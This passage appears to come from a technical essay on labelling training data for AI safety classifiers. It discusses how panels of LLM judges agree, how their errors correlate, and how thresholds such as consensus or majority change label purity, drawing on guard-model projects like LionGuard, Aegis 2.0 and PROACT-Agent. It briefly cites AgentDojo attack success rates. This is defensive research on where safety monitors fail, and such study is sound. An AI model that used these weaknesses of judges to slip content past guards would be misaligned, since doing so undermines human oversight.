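6. GPT-4o drafts a five-grade rubric for each rule. Three judges (Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Command R+) explain and grade every response, and their average grade becomes the training target.
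7. The builder balances the data and trains a student with about 2 billion parameters, which predicts a separate grade for each rule.

The grades confirm that target labels are unreliable. Responses from one uncensored model, WizardLM, averaged 3.5 out of 5, although it was told to break the rule. A filter that required target labels to agree with the judges would have discarded many of these responses, but PAM keeps them with a milder grade.

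The rubric itself can also cause judges to disagree. For medical advice, a grade of 1 covers a response that prescribes a treatment without a disclaimer, and a grade of 5 requires a prominent disclaimer and no diagnosis. A response that prescribes a treatment with a prominent disclaimer fits neither description, so judges have to decide which matters more and may grade it differently.

To balance the data, Fatehkia and colleagues sort the examples into eight bands, from 1.0–1.5 to 4.5–5.0, and cut the larger bands to the size of the smallest. Without this step, the student would train mostly on extreme grades and learn little about the middle. If the smallest band had 2,000 examples, 16,000 would remain in total.

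Balancing also puts many disputed examples in the training data. The average of three whole-number grades is always a whole number, or a whole number plus one-third or two-thirds. The bands 1.5–2.0, 2.5–3.0 and 3.5–4.0 therefore contain only averages such as 2.67, which occur when the judges disagree. These bands make up three-eighths of the balanced data, and a filter that required consensus would remove every example in them.

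To test the design, Fatehkia and colleagues trained several versions of the student and compared their grades with the average grade from three human experts. The table gives the mean absolute error, in grade points, for four rules. The last two rows come from a simpler pipeline, in which three models each wrote and graded their own examples.

| Training data | Under 13 | Vegan diets | Middle Eastern norms | Medical advice |
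|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three judges | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Command R+ only | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B only | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 72B only | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Average, no balancing | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Simple pipeline, 6,000 examples | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| Simple pipeline, 120,000 examples | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 1.34 |

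Averaging the three judges' grades gave the lowest error on three of the four rules, though the gain on vegan diets was too small to matter. On medical advice, averaging did worse than Gemma alone, because Gemma was by far the best judge of that rule and the other two made the average less accurate. A builder who had tested the judges on a gold set for each rule would have known to use only Gemma there. Averaging is a reasonable default for a builder who can't tell which judge is best.

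Balancing helped on three rules and made almost no difference on the fourth. Twenty times more data from the simple pipeline reduced the error on vegan diets and Middle Eastern norms, increased it on content for children and left it almost unchanged on medical advice. Fatehkia and colleagues suspect overfitting. Another possibility is that each model graded its own examples, so more data repeated the same grading mistakes. The full pipeline had about 39,000 medical examples, half of them Arabic translations, and still did much better than the simple one with 120,000. Because the two pipelines differ in many ways, we can't tell from this how more data would affect the full one.

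The method isn't free, even without annotators. Generating the data took about 21 hours per policy on four high-end graphics processors.

### The jury in Aegis 2.0

Ghosh and colleagues used a jury of three models (Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 27B) to repair human labels that covered each conversation as a whole. If most annotators had marked a conversation safe, the response was safe too. When most had marked it unsafe, the jury judged the response separately, because the fault might lie entirely with the user's request and the response might be a polite refusal.

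Each juror gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the categories of harm. The majority decides the verdict, but the final list includes every category that any juror named. If one juror answers "unsafe: violence", another "unsafe: criminal planning" and the third "safe", the response gets the label "unsafe" with both categories.

The union rarely misses a category, but it lets in more wrong ones. Suppose each of three jurors independently adds a particular wrong category 10% of the time. The union will include it 27% of the time, compared with about 3% if categories also needed a majority. That error rate may be acceptable when the list only explains why the system blocked a message, but the union would be a poor rule for training a classifier that has to tell the categories apart.

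The student classified responses substantially better when trained on the jury's labels than when trained on labels for the whole conversation. That baseline was weak because the conversation labels counted refusals as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues did not test the jury against its best single member. They also chose the jurors and prompts by how well the resulting labels correlated with those of WildGuard, another guard model, whose licence prevented them from using it directly. Sharing WildGuard's mistakes would have raised a jury's correlation, which is a good reason to select on human labels instead when they are available.

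### How scale and wording move a score

Whole-number grades lose differences that are visible in the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2, and gives another a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4. It prints a 3 for both. The expected grade, the sum of each grade times its probability, is 2.6 for the first and 3.4 for the second. Fatehkia and colleagues count grades of 3 or less as violations when they need yes-or-no labels for their benchmark. Under that rule, both responses are violations if the printed grade is used, but only the first is if the expected grade is used.

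*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's grades conflict with its choices when it compares two responses directly. For Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate was 23.3% of pairs with five-point grades and 14.9% with expected grades on a 100-point scale. For GPT-4o, it fell from 28.0% to 22.6%. Part of the drop occurs because a finer scale produces fewer ties, and a tie counts as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one response. The test questions were about general helpfulness, so the rates for safety judgements may differ.

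Wording seems to matter even more. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as judges of answers, dialogues and summaries, with five wordings of each prompt. A language model wrote four of the wordings as paraphrases of the original, and people checked that they described the same task. When a model saw the same prompt five times at a temperature near 0, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it fell to 0.24 by the paper's headline figure, or 0.40 in a breakdown by type of judge. Human annotators working from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

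Some of the paraphrases shift the question slightly. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a stricter standard. But the human annotators were far more consistent across the same paraphrases, so these shifts can't account for most of the drop. Temperature also has a large effect. Raising it to 0.7 with the prompt unchanged reduced kappa to 0.39.

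The final label is often more stable than the agreement score. In yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. In graded tasks, it did so only 44% of the time, partly because often no grade had a majority. Extra wordings may therefore correct few labels for a builder who needs only "harmful" or "harmless", but the builder can use them to find messages whose labels change with the wording.

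Rewriting the policy to raise a low agreement score may not make the judges agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five judges on three datasets that already had human labels. A model clarified the annotation guidelines without seeing those labels. The judges then agreed more often with one another, but no more often with people.

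## What agreement shows about whether a label is correct

Judges agree on a label either because it is right or because they have all made the same mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, three judges will rarely make the same one, so their agreement is strong evidence that the label is right. But language models often make mistakes on the same examples. When they do, a stricter filter can make the training data less accurate.

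### Three judges whose errors are independent

Errors are independent if, for a message with a given correct label, one judge being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. We can then multiply the probabilities. In the running example, there are 10,000 candidates, and each of three judges is right 85% of the time.

| Judges that are right | Probability | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85³ = 0.6141 | 6,141 |
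| 2 | 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.3251 | 3,251 |
| 1 | 3 × 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.0574 | 574 |
| 0 | 0.15³ = 0.0034 | 34 |

All three judges agree when all are right or all are wrong, which happens on 6,175 of the 10,000 candidates. They are right on 6,141 of these, so 99.5% of the labels kept under consensus are right. The judges split two to one on the other 3,825 candidates, and the majority is right on 3,251 of them (85%). If the builder instead keeps all 10,000 candidates with the majority's label, 93.9% of the labels are right.

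That is no better than asking one judge. When the judges are equally accurate, a vote for a label and a vote against it cancel out, which leaves a single vote. If a judges vote for a label and b vote against it, and both labels were equally likely beforehand, then

odds that the label is right = (0.85 / 0.15)^(a − b)

The odds that the majority label is correct are 182 to 1 for a three-to-nothing vote and 5.7 to 1 for a two-to-one vote. If the judges' errors are independent, the consensus filter reduces the number of wrong labels from the 1,500 that a single judge would leave to 34, and requiring five judges to agree would make 99.98% of the kept labels correct.

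### When the judges share some errors

Now suppose every judge gives the same wrong label to 500 of the candidates, or 5%. This could happen with the counterfeit-money requests that the chemical-weapons constitution counts as harmless. On the other 9,500 candidates, the judges behave as before.

With three judges, consensus keeps:

- 9,500 × 0.6141 = 5,834 candidates with the right label
- 9,500 × 0.0034 = 32 candidates that all three happened to get wrong
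- all 500 candidates with the shared error

That makes 6,366 candidates, of which 5,834 (91.6%) have the right label. With five judges, the number with the right label falls to 9,500 × 0.85⁵ = 4,215. Only about one coincidental error passes the filter, but all 500 shared errors still pass, so the share of right labels falls to 89.4%.

The general formula shows why. Write n for the number of judges, p for the chance that a judge is right on an ordinary candidate, q for 1 − p, and s for the share of candidates with a shared error. Then

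wrong labels per right label = [s + (1 − s)qⁿ] / [(1 − s)pⁿ]

Adding a judge shrinks both qⁿ and pⁿ, so the filter removes more coincidental errors but also more good examples. The shared errors, s, pass however many judges there are. Once few coincidental errors are left, another judge mostly removes good examples.

| Judges that must agree | Kept | Wrong labels kept | Purity | Purity if all errors were independent |
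|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,925 | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 7,578 | 714 | 90.6% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 6,366 | 532 | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 4,716 | 501 | 89.4% | 99.98% |
| 9 | 2,700 | 500 | 81.5% | over 99.99% |

The shared errors also lower each judge's overall accuracy from 85% to 80.75%, but the result doesn't depend on that drop. If the judges do better on the ordinary candidates, so that each is right 85% of the time overall, purity still falls from 93.0% with three judges to 91.6% with five.

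With five judges, the filter lowers purity. Keeping all 10,000 candidates with their majority labels would give a purity of 92.5%, because the majority label is correct for 95.2% of the 5,284 candidates that the filter rejects. When the vote is four to one, the majority label is correct 99.5% of the time, because the 500 shared errors all get unanimous votes.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect in police line-ups. Suppose 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper also cites an ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges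 unanimously condemned him to death.

The calculation for the judges is deliberately extreme because it assumes that no judge avoids a shared error. In a real panel, one judge often avoids an error that the others make, so adding a judge may catch it. Whether a stricter filter helps therefore depends on how much the judges' errors overlap, which has to be measured.

### How often models make the same mistakes

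*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

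With only two labels, two judges that are both wrong always agree. What matters for a safety filter is therefore how often they are wrong on the same messages. The usual measure is the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same messages. For two judges that are each wrong with probability q,

chance that both are wrong = q² + ρq(1 − q)

In the newest measurements, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) had models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with existing labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, average accuracy was 71% and the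 correlation was 0.60.

If the errors of two judges in the running example had a correlation of 0.6, both would be wrong on 9.9% of candidates, compared with 2.25% under independence. Keeping only the candidates they agree on would give 89.0% purity instead of 97.0%, so the second judge would add 4 points to the first judge's 85% instead of 12. The scenario with 500 shared errors has a correlation of only 0.22, so it isn't pessimistic by this measure. However, the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often three or more are wrong together.

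For larger panels, the best evidence comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous answers from independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these items and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22. In a task with two labels, models that were all wrong would always agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

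Agreement was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented. The results showed no sign of the reversal in the five-judge example.

Some of the shared errors may come from wrong reference labels. Good judges will all appear to err on an item whose label is wrong, which could explain part of the high correlation between the most accurate models' errors. Human annotators also disagreed on many of Kohli's items. But when Kohli looked only at items on which at least 80% of annotators agreed, the judges' errors were nearly as dependent on each other as they were across all items.

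Both papers summarise this dependence as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, the formula's result can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many judges the builder adds. This number describes how much independent information the votes contain, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

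Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reduce their correlation much. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Rewording the prompt and raising the temperature barely changed the overall correlation, and asking the models to reason first raised it to 0.46.

Mixing strong and weak models did reduce the overlap in errors, but the weak models also made more of them. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07 on the general benchmark. On the safety pairs, the majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven models was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. With only 300 pairs, this gap could be due to chance, and on the general benchmark the three leading models did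 better than the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

### Why repeated runs of one model are the weakest check

Repeated runs show only how consistent a judge's answers are. If a judge has a 0.99 probability of giving the same wrong label on each run, ten runs will all return that label 90% of the time. At a temperature near 0, filtering by agreement between repeated runs will keep nearly all of the 1,500 errors that one judge makes in the running example.

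Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors of this kind on trivia and science questions. They randomly sampled each answer 15 times and called an error self-consistent if every sample repeated it. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, repeated sampling can reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors.

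Comparing answers from two models catches more errors than comparing repeated answers from one. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This overlap is lower than the other studies would suggest, probably because an open question has many possible wrong answers. It would be higher in a task with only two possible labels.

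Rewording the prompt is better than repeating it, but the votes still come from one model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average kappa of 0.62 between the judgments one Claude Sonnet model gave under different prompts, and 0.47 when the prompts were spread over three models. The three models mostly received different prompts, so the second figure reflects differences in both model and prompt.

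*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon project, offers a cleaner comparison. It checked synthetic labels with 21 judges, each pairing one of seven models with one of three prompts. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. A single judge was right 88.0% of the time on average. With three calls, the majority vote was right 89.9% of the time when one model answered all three prompts and 91.8% when three models answered one prompt each. All 21 judges together were right 95.2% of the time, although they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

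### What people found when they checked the agreed labels

SynthAVE also includes one of the few audits of labels that a panel had accepted. Its data are 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in four languages. Each comes with a claim, such as that the product is silver, and a target label that marks the claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it or left open. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the target label without human review if a majority of the 21 judges agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. An expert labelled the other 1,416.

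The expert found the target label wrong in 66.8% of these contested cases. The panel's label was right in 786 of them (56%), and in another 160 both the panel and the generator were wrong. A contested label was therefore probably wrong, but replacing it with the panel's choice would have left many errors.

If every accepted label were right, the generator's accuracy would be 92.6%. To test this, an annotator checked 400 accepted labels and overturned none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed, and 12 of the 300 (4.0%) on which some had dissented. Unanimous cases made up 40.8% of the accepted labels, so the error rates combine as follows:

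errors among accepted labels = 0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4.0% = 2.37%

errors among all target labels = 0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%

The generator's accuracy was therefore 90.5%, about two points lower than it had appeared. After the expert corrected the contested cases, the only errors left were among the accepted labels, 2.37% of which were wrong, so the estimated accuracy was 97.9%.

The first annotator could see the panel's labels while checking them, which may have made agreement more likely. A second annotator, who couldn't see the panel's labels, also overturned none of the unanimous labels and overturned 5 of the 300 others. With that count, the generator's accuracy would be 91.7%. The paper reports that the two annotators disagreed on five of the 400 labels, which doesn't fit overturn counts of 12 and 5, so the 4.0% is best treated as approximate.

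Finding no errors in 100 unanimous labels is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The task was also easier to judge than safety. Whether a description mentions a silver finish is usually a matter of fact, while labelling a question about reading an ex-partner's messages requires interpreting the policy. Kohli's unanimous panel was wrong 9.1% of the time on a task that depended more on interpretation. I expect the error rate for a safety policy to be closer to Kohli's, particularly near the boundary, but nobody seems to have published a comparable audit.

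### Scoring a dataset by its own votes

A builder who has not audited the labels may use the votes to measure their quality. *PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a dataset of 155,780 situations that an AI agent might face, each labelled safe or unsafe to continue. Four models vote on each situation. If they all agree, their answer becomes the label. Otherwise, a fifth model reads the votes and decides.

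The same four models then supply the votes for a Data Quality Score, which counts how many of them agree with each final label:

score = 90V + 150 × min(D, 0.20) − 100N − 80A

V is the share of labels that at least three of the four models support, D is the share that exactly three support, A is the share that exactly two support, and N is the share that at most one supports. The D term is a bonus for difficult examples, and the cap stops it from growing once they exceed 20% of the data.

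Because of this bonus, a higher score doesn't even mean more agreement. A dataset on which all four models always agree scores 90, but it scores 120 if one model dissents, whether on a fifth of the labels or on all of them.

The score also can't show whether the labels are correct. If someone swapped "safe" and "unsafe" in every vote and every final label, each label would have as many supporters as before, and the score would be the same. But it can show how often the committee was divided and how often the fifth model sided with a minority, which helps a builder find ambiguous cases or a faulty prompt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the score isn't independent human validation.

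There is some outside evidence that the labels are useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that checks whether attacks make an agent do what the attacker wants, a guard trained on the data cut the attacks' success rate from 20.8% to 0.4%. This result supports the dataset as a whole, but it can't show which labels are wrong.

More elaborate ways of combining votes face the same problem. The Dawid–Skene method (1979) estimates each judge's error rate from the votes and weights the judges accordingly. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the correct label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* points out that language models often violate this assumption, and that ignoring the dependence can produce confident wrong answers. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%).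 A method that models the dependence may do better, but its users still need a reason from outside the votes to believe that a group of agreeing judges is right.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for guards that handle images as well as text, uses existing labels to estimate the probability of harm for each pattern of judge votes. Its three judges are guard models, one with three possible answers and two with two, so there are twelve possible patterns. *SafeAtlas-VL* ran the judges on a separate labelled dataset, BeaverTails-V, measured how often examples with each pattern were unsafe, and grouped the patterns into five levels of risk. The estimates account for errors that the judges share, but they carry over to new data only if BeaverTails-V resembles that data and was labelled under the same policy.

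The simplest outside check for a builder with a new policy is to have people label a random sample of the messages that passed the filter. In the running example with three judges, a sample of 100 would contain one wrong label or none if the judges' errors were independent, and about eight if the judges shared errors on 5% of candidates.

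## Choosing the agreement threshold

Most builders choose an agreement threshold by rule of thumb, such as a majority of the judges, consensus, or a round number like 0.9, and few report trying another value. A threshold from another project is a poor guide because the same vote can be strong evidence for a label in one pool of messages and weak evidence in another. Builders have to train at least one classifier per threshold to find out which threshold produces the best one.

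### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

The running example has equal numbers of harmful and harmless candidates, so a two-to-one vote is right 85% of the time for either label. Suppose the builder instead collects 10,000 real messages, 600 of them harmful. Each of the three judges is still right 85% of the time on both kinds, and their errors are independent.

| Votes | Messages | Majority label wrong |
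|---|---|---|
| 3 harmful | 400 | 7.9% |
| 2 harmful, 1 harmless | 734 | 73.4% |
| 1 harmful, 2 harmless | 3,091 | 1.1% |
| 3 harmless | 5,775 | under 0.1% |

A two-to-one vote for "harmful" is now wrong almost three times out of four. Harmless messages are so common that those misread by two judges outnumber the harmful messages with the same vote. If a judges vote "harmful" and b vote "harmless", then

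odds that the message is harmful = (0.06 / 0.94) × (0.85 / 0.15)^(a − b)

The first factor is the odds before any votes are counted. It equals 1 in the balanced pool and can be left out, but here it lowers the odds after a two-to-one vote from 5.7 to 0.36.

With an agreement threshold of two-thirds, about half of the "harmful" labels in this pool would be wrong. A threshold of 1 avoids this but discards 3,091 messages with a two-to-one vote for "harmless", nearly all of them correctly labelled. Setting a different threshold for each label works better. Requiring a unanimous vote for "harmful" and a majority for "harmless" keeps 9,266 messages at 99.3% purity, while requiring a unanimous vote for both keeps 6,175 at 99.5%.

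The best threshold also depends on how the builder measures success. *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (Yoo, Zhang and Cao, 2025) reports one of the few full comparisons, on a task unrelated to safety. A teacher model assigned patents to technical classes and explained each choice. Each example then received a trust score, the average of three numbers: how similar the teacher's explanations were across repeated runs, how well the explanation fitted the class definition, and how plausible a second model rated it. The researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student at each of five thresholds.

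| Trust score above | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.821 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 0.828 | 0.421 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.439 |
| 0.8 | 0.890 | 0.462 |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.404 |

Micro-F1, which pools all decisions and so mostly reflects the common classes, was highest at a threshold of 0.9. Macro-F1, which weights every class equally, was highest at 0.8. Yoo and colleagues think the strictest filter removed too many examples of the rare classes. Safety classifiers also have rare classes, such as an uncommon type of self-harm message, and a builder who looks only at overall F1 may not notice that the filter has removed most examples of one.

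At the 0.9 threshold, students with 3 to 4 billion parameters had a macro-F1 of 0.50 to 0.56. A strict filter may therefore harm larger students less, but the other thresholds were tried only on the smallest student.

### Rules in common use

Majority voting with an odd number of judges discards no examples. *Safety Direction Adapter* used it with three judges to label all of its roughly 276,000 responses, after rejecting a rule that let a single vote decide the label. A separate model checked a sample of the majority labels, and most of its disagreements were on responses where the three judges had split.

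Larger panels allow rules between majority and consensus. *Do Encoders Suffice?* labels a response harmless only if none of its seven judges votes "harmful", and harmful if at least five do. Dropping responses with one to four harmful votes cut the data from about 563,000 examples to 307,000. The looser rule for "harmful" makes sense with this panel because two of the judges, Llama Guard 3 and 4, missed more than half of the harmful examples in the paper's test, so few harmful responses would get all seven votes. With a different panel, or a pool with few harmful responses, the builder might need the stricter rule for "harmful" instead.

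Another common rule is to keep labels whose confidence score is above a round number, often 0.95. This doesn't mean that 95% of the kept labels are right. *CoVar* (2026), which trains image models on their own confident predictions, reports that predictions above such a cutoff were right less often than their scores implied. Raising the cutoff left fewer but more accurate labels, and no single value gave both high accuracy and high coverage.

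A round-number threshold is easier to defend when the scores fall into two separate groups. The scores from Astroware's refusal filter have a gap around the cutoff, so a somewhat higher or lower cutoff would have worked equally well. Agreement scores from a small panel rarely have such a clear gap, because borderline messages are spread across every possible vote split.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, from Apple, tries to create a gap between suspicious examples and the rest. It trains a model on the unfiltered data and measures the loss on each example, which is high when the model's prediction contradicts the label. An extra term in the training objective spreads the losses out so that suspicious examples form a separate group, which the builder removes. This cleaning raised F1 on all four test sets, for example from 0.49 to 0.59 on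 ToxicChat. But on two of them it slightly lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises performance over all decision thresholds.

At a later stage, the same project drops the 20% of examples with the highest loss, a figure it calls a heuristic. Dropping a fixed share makes the size of the dataset predictable, but the share doesn't depend on how many labels are wrong. If 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, dropping 2,000 examples removes at least 1,500 correctly labelled ones. If 3,000 are wrong, at least 1,000 wrong labels remain.

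Apple's project also has a rule that combines a majority vote with confidence. Several models judge each example and rate their confidence. The rule discards an example if the majority contradicts its existing label and the confidence is above a cutoff, which the paper doesn't specify. It also discards any example labelled with a type of harm that the judges don't find, and keeps the rest.

Raising this confidence cutoff removes less data, not more as a cutoff normally would, because only a confident objection from the judges can remove an example. The filter keeps a "harmful" label only if the judges support it, but keeps a "harmless" label unless they object with high confidence. It therefore removes softened messages that are still labelled "harmful", but can keep harmful messages labelled "harmless" if the judges are unsure. A builder who worries more about missed harm might want to reverse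 these rules.

The last rule is to tune the threshold on validation data, a labelled set that the builder uses to compare settings. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, do this for a student that explains its decisions. The teacher receives a message with its correct label and writes an explanation. A model then gives one score for how well the explanation applies the policy and another for how well the label follows from the explanation. The filter uses a weighted average of the two:

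score = λ × (policy score) + (1 − λ) × (label score)

Wang and colleagues chose the threshold on the validation set but don't report its value, so nobody else can reuse it or see how much difference it made. They do report the effect of removing each part of the score. The 7-billion-parameter student's average F1 on prompts fell from 81.6% to 79.9% without the policy score and to 80.9% without the label score. So the choice of score can matter as well as the cutoff.

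This filter doesn't reliably catch wrong labels. The teacher has the label before it writes, so a capable teacher may produce a persuasive explanation for a wrong label, and the example may pass.

### Majority or consensus in the LionGuard classifiers

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has compared majority voting with consensus for two successive safety classifiers. The first, *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024), was built for Singlish, an English-based creole. Its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, are long outdated, but the same choices arise today. The texts were real comments from online forums, half from threads likely to contain abuse and half from other threads.

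Before labelling the 138,000 texts, the researchers labelled 200 themselves, picking difficult ones that models were likely to get wrong. This small set was enough to rule out a fourth candidate judge, Llama 2, which called nearly every text unsafe. It had a recall of 100% and a precision of 73.0%. Flagging every text would have given a precision of 71.5%, the share of the 200 texts that were unsafe. Under a consensus rule, Llama 2 would have removed almost every safe text from the training data.

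Foo and Khoo then compared consensus and majority voting for the remaining three judges. Consensus had the higher F1 against the expert labels but covered fewer texts. They chose consensus because they put accurate labels first. It kept 99,597 of the 138,000 texts (72.2%).

The F1 score for consensus covers only texts on which all three judges agreed. Majority voting gives those texts the same labels, so consensus can score higher only by leaving out the texts on which the judges split. The comparison shows that split votes are less reliable, as expected, but it doesn't show that a student model learns more without them. The finished student will also have to classify messages like these.

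Scoring only the agreed texts can also mislead a builder who is choosing a prompt or a judge. If a new prompt makes the judges disagree on all the hard texts, F1 rises because only the easy ones are left. Foo and Khoo guarded against this by reporting both F1 and how often the judges agreed. Their full prompt, with Singlish examples and step-by-step instructions, did best on both.

A later check with 95 crowdworkers has a similar gap. Three workers judged whether each of 11,997 texts was safe, and all three agreed on only 52.9% of them. When the three workers agreed and the three models agreed, the two groups gave the same label to 94.1% of the texts. But this comparison covers 3,332 texts (28% of the sample), which were probably the easiest ones. Only about 6% of the models' labels were "unsafe", so the overall match rate is also a poor measure of how reliable the "unsafe" labels were.

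Consensus kept 72% of the texts for LionGuard, while the three judges in *Safety Direction Adapter* were unanimous on only 22% of responses. The same rule with the same number of judges can therefore discard a minority of the data or most of it. LionGuard's judges agreed more often because most of the texts were harmless and Foo and Khoo had already removed the judge that disagreed most.

For the second classifier, *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with six human annotators using the Alt-Test and kept the three models closest to the annotators. It also tried three ways of using the votes: discarding every text without consensus, keeping the majority label, and keeping the majority label but weighting the text in training by that label's share of the votes, so that a two-to-one text would count two-thirds as much as a unanimous one. Requiring consensus worked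 best, though the paper gives no figures.

LionGuard 2's final training set had 26,207 texts, about a quarter as many as the first LionGuard used. On a Singlish benchmark from an overlapping team, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1%, compared with 58.4% for an updated version of the first LionGuard. The judges, harm categories and underlying language model had also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter. The result shows that a small, strictly filtered set can be enough, at least when the classifier builds on a strong existing model. LionGuard 2 does this with a tiny classifier whose inputs are OpenAI's embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning.

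This team probably lost little by discarding the disputed texts, because after the vote they removed near-duplicates and many safe texts anyway, the latter to balance the data. A builder who has to pay for every synthetic message, or who has few harmful ones, loses more by requiring consensus.

### Why one cutoff for both labels can backfire

The best evidence on separate thresholds comes from *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026), a study of matching the garbled name on a card payment to the right business. Two models each see about 20 candidate businesses and either choose one, with a confidence score, or answer that none fits. If both choose the same business with enough confidence, the pair becomes a positive example. If neither makes a confident choice, the payment becomes a negative example, labelled "no match".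 The researchers tested the rule on 2,000 payments that experts had already labelled.

Raising a single confidence cutoff makes the positive labels cleaner by removing doubtful choices. It also makes the negative labels less accurate, because those choices then count as "no match" even though the model did find a business. With a cutoff of 0.86 for both labels, 86 negative labels were wrong. Lowering the cutoff for negatives to 0.80 while keeping 0.86 for positives reduced that to 46.

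| Cutoff for positives / negatives | Kept | Wrong positives | Wrong negatives | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 89.7% | 12 | 46 | 96.77% |
| 0.86 / 0.86 | 84.8% | 5 | 86 | 94.64% |
| 0.86 / 0.80 | 81.7% | 5 | 46 | 96.88% |

With the separate cutoffs, the two judges labelled 1,633 of the 2,000 payments. Of those labels, 96.88% were correct, but accuracy was much higher for positive labels (99.47%) than for negative ones (93.38%). Either judge alone, with the same cutoffs, kept more payments, but just under 95% of its labels were correct.

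The separate cutoffs raised purity by only 0.11 points over a single cutoff of 0.70, and 155 of the 162 positive labels they removed were correct. Huang and colleagues accept that the single cutoff is reasonable when volume matters more than purity. They did not train a student, so their results can't show which set would be more useful.

The same mistake can happen with a safety judge that reports a probability of harm. If the builder labels messages "harmful" at 0.9 or above and "harmless" otherwise, a message that the judge scored at 0.85, meaning probably harmful, becomes a harmless training example. Raising the cutoff to 0.95 makes this worse. The builder should instead label messages "harmful" above a high cutoff and "harmless" below a low one, such as 0.1, and set aside everything in between.

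No cutoff could remove the 46 wrong negatives. In 43 of them, both models had answered that no business fitted, so there was no confidence score to filter on. These errors are among the accepted labels, so a builder who reviews only the disagreements will never see them. The same applies to errors shared across a safety panel.

### Choosing a value by auditing a sample

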